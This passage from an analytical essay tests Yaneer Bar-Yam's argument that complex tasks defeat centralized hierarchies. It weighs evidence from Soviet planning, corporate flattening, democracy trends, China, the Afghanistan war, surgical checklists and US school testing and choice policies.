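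Incentives are a third explanation. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so managers had a reason to hide what their factories could produce. The Hungarian economist János Kornai added that socialist firms had little reason to control their costs, because the state would rescue them if they lost money. A planner with unlimited capacity would still have had both problems. Comparing East with West Germany, or North with South Korea, doesn't separate the three explanations, because the planned economies had overloaded planners, poor local knowledge and bad incentives at the same time.

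A failing economy also does not always bring down a government. Cuba and North Korea, which Bar-Yam lists as exceptions, had severe shortages in the 1990s and kept their regimes. In the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev chose to loosen political control, and in 1989 he did not send troops to save the communist governments of eastern Europe. Bar-Yam's argument may help explain why Soviet shops were badly stocked, but it explains much less about why the state ended when it did.

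### Whether flatter firms moved decisions down

Companies provide a better test, because there are many of them and some have kept records of who reports to whom. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American firms from 1986 to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter.

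Layers of management were disappearing as business became more complicated, which seems to fit Bar-Yam's prediction, but an organization chart doesn't show who makes the decisions. A chief executive might remove a layer to leave the division heads alone or to supervise them more closely.

Wulf looked into this in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), using interviews with executives and data on how they spent their time as well as the charts. She found that flattening had typically moved control and decisions to the top, and that chief executives had become more involved with the divisions. This counts against Bar-Yam's interpretation of corporate restructuring, in which the people at the top withdraw to finance and mergers while others take over the coordination. He could reply that seven or more executives who confer with each other are a small network, but that network is at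 the top of the hierarchy, so it is little evidence of whether people lower down have begun to coordinate without their bosses.

Some evidence does favor moving decisions down the hierarchy. Ross Dawson's *Study* summarizes work by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen on firms during the recession that began in 2007. Sales fell less and productivity grew faster at decentralized firms than at centralized ones. A recession brings unfamiliar problems quickly, so this is roughly when Bar-Yam would expect a central decision-maker to do badly. However, "decentralized" here means that headquarters gave plant managers more authority. That is delegation within a hierarchy, and it would help even if the managers of different plants never spoke to each other.

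### Democracies, autocracies and China

The political trend that Bar-Yam described in the 1990s has not continued. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg classifies the world's governments each year. Its *Democracy Report 2025* counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. In 1997 Bar-Yam wrote that Cuba had the only dictatorship left in the western hemisphere. V-Dem now also classifies Venezuela, Nicaragua and El Salvador as autocracies.

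There are still far more democracies than in the early 1970s, and a trend over centuries can survive a few bad decades. But Bar-Yam's argument gives no reason to expect a reversal that has lasted this long, since he thinks the demands on societies keep rising, which should put steady pressure on central control.

A defender of the argument could say that counts of democracies measure the wrong thing, because an election changes how a country chooses its leader but not necessarily how many decisions pass through that leader. In Chile, for example, Augusto Pinochet's military government introduced free-market policies in the 1970s, so the state had stopped coordinating much of the economy long before the country became a democracy in 1990. This defence is fair, but it also removes most of the value of Bar-Yam's Latin American table as evidence.

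China is the hardest case for Bar-Yam's argument, because it has remained a one-party state while its economy has grown several times over and moved into very complex industries. Bar-Yam's answer in 1997 was that China had kept its communist government but allowed a fast-growing free market. The economist Chenggang Xu went further in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011), arguing that the central government controls the appointment of officials, while provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy, compete with each other and try out new policies. Local governments do more than four fifths of China's public spending. China is therefore far from an idealized hierarchy, so its success does not refute a limit on such hierarchies.

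But if the reply is applied to every case, so that autocracies that do well are assumed to have delegated and those that fail are assumed to have been too centralized, no country could count as evidence against Bar-Yam's thesis. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how centralized a state is before knowing how well it does, for example by recording which decisions need approval from the top and whether agencies and firms may settle matters directly with each other.

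Bar-Yam's thesis would be in serious doubt if states rated as highly centralized did as well as others, for decades, at work whose parts depend closely on each other and keep changing. China may provide part of such a test, because Xi Jinping has brought many decisions back to the party's central leadership since 2012. The thesis would gain support if coordination failures increased in the areas where Xi centralized decisions, without a similar increase where local officials and firms kept their freedom. Slower growth would be weaker evidence, because China also has an ageing population and a property slump.

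## Military, health care and education as test cases

In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam applied his argument to real institutions. He thought armies learned faster than hospitals or schools because armies soon found out when something had gone wrong, and he used military lessons as a model for the other two.

Bar-Yam often treats the failure of a hierarchy and the failure of a uniform rule as the same problem. A hierarchy fails when work that needs coordinating has to pass through somebody who can't keep up, while a uniform rule fails when people in different situations all have to do the same thing. Either can happen without the other. A general can send each unit a different order, and doctors can agree on a standard dose without anyone commanding them. Bar-Yam links the two because managers who can't decide every case tend to impose one rule on all of them. But most of his examples from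 medicine and schools concern rules, and a harmful rule is not evidence that a manager was overloaded.

### Matching armies to terrain

In January 2000 Bar-Yam lectured to the Strategic Studies Group, a team of rising officers who spend a year working for the head of the US Navy on new ways of fighting. He then taught each year's group. He developed his chapter on war from a report he wrote for the Navy in 2003.

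The chapter contrasts the Gulf War with the Vietnam War. In 1991 the United States and its allies spent four months assembling more than half a million troops to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and the ground campaign took four days. A few arrows on a map could show what happened, while a map of the Vietnam War would have had to show small units, or even individuals, moving in all directions among enemies and bystanders. The United States had far more troops there and still lost. Bar-Yam mentions the usual explanations, such as a lack of will and unclear objectives, but emphasizes that a force built for large-scale action was fighting a war that required many different small actions.

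His remedy is to match the force to the terrain. Large ships suit the open ocean, which is the simplest place to fight, tanks suit deserts and plains, and infantry suits towns and forests. Marines, who train to act in small independent groups, suit shorelines, with their reefs, marshes and harbours full of civilian boats. Special Forces work in still smaller teams. Because of the trade-off between scales, no force can be the best at everything. In 2000, for example, attackers in a small boat bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in a harbour, where its crew could not easily tell friend from enemy.

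In 2004, Bar-Yam counted Afghanistan as a success by this standard and Iraq as a mismatch. American special operators had helped Afghan allies overthrow the Taliban in late 2001. But the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, after a war that followed a pattern Bar-Yam had described. He wrote that the Soviet Union had won territory quickly in Afghanistan and then lost the war in many small actions over several years, and he considered this typical of large-scale approaches to complex problems.

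A defender could credit the small teams with the victory of 2001 and blame the defeat on the United States later sending about 100,000 troops and trying to build a state. The *Second Interim Report* (2025) of the Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to review the war, partly supports this. It describes a narrow counterterrorism mission that grew into state-building. After ten years al-Qaeda was much weaker, but the efforts to contain the Taliban and build Afghan institutions were in trouble.

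Reports from the government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction provide more direct support. The final report covered $148.2 billion of reconstruction money and called the mission a failure (Arroyo, 2025, *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit*). An earlier review, *What We Need to Learn* (2021), criticized American officials for imposing formal courts, a uniform model that failed in a country that settled 80 to 90 per cent of its disputes informally. A third report gave six reasons for the fall of the Afghan government. One was that Afghan leaders did not believe the Americans would really leave (Myers, 2022, *Afghan government didn’t think US would actually leave, report finds*). Another, which does concern hierarchy, was that the government was highly centralized, although the inspector general listed this together with corruption and a lack of legitimacy.

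Other evidence fits Bar-Yam's account less well. The Afghanistan War Commission is examining whether American agencies had strategies that made sense separately but clashed when combined. Giving each agency more independence would not have solved such a problem, though better lateral connections might have. The Taliban could also get support inside Pakistan, which no reorganization of American forces would have changed. The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) attributes the defeat to particular decisions and treats it as avoidable. If that is right, the same organization might have won by making better decisions.

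The official Afghanistan War Commission (2026) had conducted 381 interviews by the end of July and hopes to publish its conclusions in August 2027. One of its themes, "Top-down Strategy and Ground-level Realities", is close to Bar-Yam's subject.

In their 2016 paper *Special Operations Forces*, Joseph Norman and Bar-Yam went beyond matching forces to terrain. They wanted small teams to stop threats early without damaging the society around them, much as the immune system protects healthy tissue. They wrote that operators need advanced training in language and culture, ongoing involvement with a community before any emergency arises, and the freedom to make local decisions. They contrasted this approach with the invasion of Iraq, which disrupted normal life and gave terrorist networks room to grow.

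Norman and Bar-Yam also saw dangers in their own proposal. Special forces had expanded so fast that they risked becoming as bureaucratic as the rest of the military, and operators with a lot of freedom could go rogue, so they would need local checks. Evidence of the second danger emerged in 2020, when an Australian military inquiry found credible information that the country's special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. The 2016 paper does not discuss that war, although special operators had been fighting in it for over fourteen years. The war would be an imperfect test of the proposal anyway, because American troops usually went home after a year or less, too soon to form the lasting local ties that Norman and Bar-Yam had in mind.

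### Budgets, prescriptions and checklists

Bar-Yam traces the troubles of American health care to the way money reaches doctors. Employers pay insurers large, regular sums that don't depend on any particular patient, while doctors choose among treatments that cost anything from tens of dollars to millions. If employers agree to raise spending by 8 per cent, all the doctors' choices have to add up to the agreed total. Bar-Yam compares the result to turbulence, in which a smooth flow breaks up into unpredictable eddies.

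Managers can't weigh every treatment, so they limit tests, drugs or days in hospital for everyone. In Bar-Yam's example, these uniform limits do the harm. A fixed budget could instead leave doctors free to decide among themselves how to spend it.

Bar-Yam would divide the health care system in two. In one part, nurses and technicians would give vaccinations and screening tests to large numbers of people, perhaps at their workplaces and without appointments. Anyone with a worrying result would go to the other part, where doctors and specialized teams would treat patients individually. He expected this to improve health and eventually lower costs.

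Later evidence supports only part of that plan. Vaccination suits mass delivery very well, but routine check-ups for healthy adults have been disappointing. In *General Health Checks in Adults for Reducing Morbidity and Mortality from Disease* (2019), Lasse Krogsbøll and colleagues reviewed trials with more than 250,000 participants and found that check-ups had little or no effect on the risk of death, so delivering them more efficiently would probably not help much.

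Bar-Yam's best example of a bottleneck in medicine is the pharmacist. A neurologist may prescribe Cerebyx for seizures and a rheumatologist may prescribe Celebrex for arthritis. Neither has much reason to think about the other's drug, but the pharmacist receives both prescriptions and has to tell them apart, in a country with about 15,000 registered drug names. Medicine divides the work among specialists, but their prescriptions come together at the pharmacist, who is overloaded as a result. Flattening the hierarchy would not fix this, because the pharmacist does not supervise the specialists.

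Bar-Yam suggests specialized pharmacists, or small teams in which the same doctors, nurses and pharmacists work together. A simpler fix is for doctors to write the condition next to the drug. For example, "Celebex; seizures" is misspelled, but it can only mean Cerebyx. He estimates the benefit of such redundancy for a patient who has ten procedures, each with a 1 per cent chance of error. The patient has roughly a 10 per cent chance of suffering at least one error. Checking two independent copies of each order against each other cuts the chance per procedure to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, and the patient's risk to about 0.1 per cent. This requires the copies to be independent, but a tired doctor may make the same mistake in both.

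Bar-Yam is much more suspicious of rules from outside. In a system as complex as health care, he writes, making everyone work the same way will nearly always do more harm than good. Surgical checklists are a good test of this claim because very different teams use them to follow the same steps. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

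*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Alex Haynes and colleagues, reports a test of a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Delhi. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may explain part of the change.

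David Urbach and colleagues found much less improvement in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but both changes could have been due to chance. In 2018 Tom Abbott and colleagues pooled eleven studies with about 453,000 patients and found that with a checklist the odds of death were about 25 per cent lower and the odds of complications about 27 per cent lower. Results varied widely between the studies, so these averages may not apply to any particular hospital.

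None of these results suggests that checklists usually do harm. Ontario may still illustrate a difference Bar-Yam cared about, between adopting a practice and having to report on it. The province made hospitals publish how often they used checklists, and they reported very high rates. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and expert on medical error, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not really used them.

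Bar-Yam also accepted standards that remove options nobody needs, such as ready-made drug doses, and warned only that a standard adult dose may not suit both a football player and a jockey. Much of the checklist fits this exception, since no patient benefits when a team forgets to confirm which operation it is doing. Other items have the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse introduce themselves and share their concerns, so a uniform rule creates lateral connections within each team. The World Health Organization also encourages hospitals to adapt the list. The exception therefore makes Bar-Yam's view consistent with checklists, but it greatly weakens the claim that uniformity almost always hurts.

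### Tests and choice in schools

Bar-Yam compares schools to a production line and standardized tests to its quality control. A complex society needs people who can do different things, so he worries that judging every child by the same tests will make them too alike. He points out that American pupils had done poorly for years on international mathematics and science tests, while the United States, with under 5 per cent of the world's people, produced more than a fifth of its output. This shows that a country can have a productive economy despite low test scores, though a rich country can prosper for many reasons even if its schools are weak.

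Bar-Yam recognizes that the quality of schools varies far too much. But what happens in one classroom has little effect on the classroom next door. Education is therefore a weak example of his limit on hierarchy, which applies only when distant parts of an organization depend on each other. A head office with almost nothing to coordinate could still do damage by making every classroom teach the same things.

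When Bar-Yam wrote the book, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 had just begun requiring states to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. Schools that missed their targets faced penalties. The law was less uniform than the system Bar-Yam feared, because each state chose its own tests and the federal penalties fell on schools rather than pupils. He predicted that high-stakes testing would bring misleading early successes and then fail, as the Soviet army had in Afghanistan.

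No Child Left Behind did have early successes. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already penalized weak schools with states that began to do so because of the law. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial gain. They found some evidence of improvement in eighth-grade mathematics and none in fourth-grade reading. The gain is hard to dismiss as misleading because Dee and Jacob used a national test that carried no penalties, so schools had little reason to coach pupils for it.

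The No Child Left Behind Act failed to meet its goal, but children's scores did not collapse. The law required every pupil to be proficient by 2014, which was never realistic, and by 2011 nearly half of schools were missing their targets. The government excused more than 40 states from parts of the law, and Congress replaced it in 2015. On the national test, the average fourth-grade mathematics score rose from 226 in 2000 to 240 in 2007 and was 241 in 2019, before it fell during the pandemic.

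Bar-Yam was right about some of the side effects. In a survey by the Center on Education Policy, 44 per cent of districts said they had cut time for other subjects or activities in elementary schools. State investigators in Atlanta found in 2011 that 178 educators had taken part in cheating on tests. But Bar-Yam worried most that people would vary less in what they can do as adults, and no study of test scores can settle whether that happened.

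He proposed three things instead:

- **Local intervention.** Teams would find out what each school needed, which might be smaller classes in one place and a new head teacher in another. He called these teams "Special Forces" and pointed to Afghanistan as the model, a comparison that has aged badly.
- **Several measures of success.** Schools would judge children on projects, portfolios and different combinations of subjects, so that there were many ways to do well.
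- **Choice.** Families would choose among teachers and schools, even if all of them were public. Bar-Yam complained that parents had more say over who fixed their car.

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the 2015 replacement, moved slightly towards the first two. It kept the annual tests but let states decide how to help most struggling schools. It also required at least one further measure of school quality, and many states chose attendance. Its effects are hard to isolate because the pandemic closed schools only a few years after it took effect.

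School choice has more evidence behind it, and the results depend on the design. In *The Impact of Public School Choice* (2024), Christopher Campos and Caitlin Kearns studied neighbourhoods of Los Angeles where families could choose among several public high schools. Achievement and college enrolment rose markedly compared with the rest of the district, and more so where schools faced more competition. This form of choice is very close to what Bar-Yam recommended. In Louisiana, by contrast, vouchers for private schools lowered mathematics scores by about 0.4 standard deviations after a year, according to *Free to Choose* (2018) by Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters. The programme had mostly attracted private schools whose enrolment was already falling, so the extra options it gave families were no better than those they already had.

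Ohio's vouchers provide the best support for using several measures. A 2016 study by David Figlio and Krzysztof Karbownik found that pupils who used them did worse on state tests than similar pupils who stayed in public schools. In 2025 Figlio, Karbownik and Matthew Chingos reported that 64 per cent of voucher users went to college, compared with 48 per cent of a matched group. The studies covered different sets of pupils, and families who seek out vouchers may differ in ways that matching misses. Still, test scores alone would have made the programme look like a failure.

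### Judging complexity before the outcome

As with his historical evidence, Bar-Yam chose all these cases himself, usually after he knew, or thought he knew, how they had turned out. He ends the book with successes such as the Marshall Plan, the New York Stock Exchange and the Linux operating system, and doesn't look for decentralized projects that failed. Cases chosen this way can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it matters.

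A larger problem is that Bar-Yam rarely measures how complex a task is before judging the organization that does it. In the chapter on medical errors, he reasons that frequent errors generally mean the system is not complex enough for its task. But an analyst who infers the mismatch from the errors can't then use it to explain them. This also makes the theory very flexible. For example, the war in Afghanistan was evidence in 2004 that small teams suit complex conflicts, and after 2021 a defender can use it as evidence that large forces don't.

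Even Bar-Yam's one large count, the 15,000 drug names, measures the options available to a doctor rather than how many of them patients need, which by his own account determines whether a standard helps or harms. Before a checklist trial, surgeons could mark which steps should be the same for every patient and which should vary. Bar-Yam's view predicts that standardizing the uniform steps will help and standardizing the variable ones will hurt. Before anyone knows which schools or military missions succeeded, researchers could similarly rate how many different responses the work requires and how much the units depend on each other.
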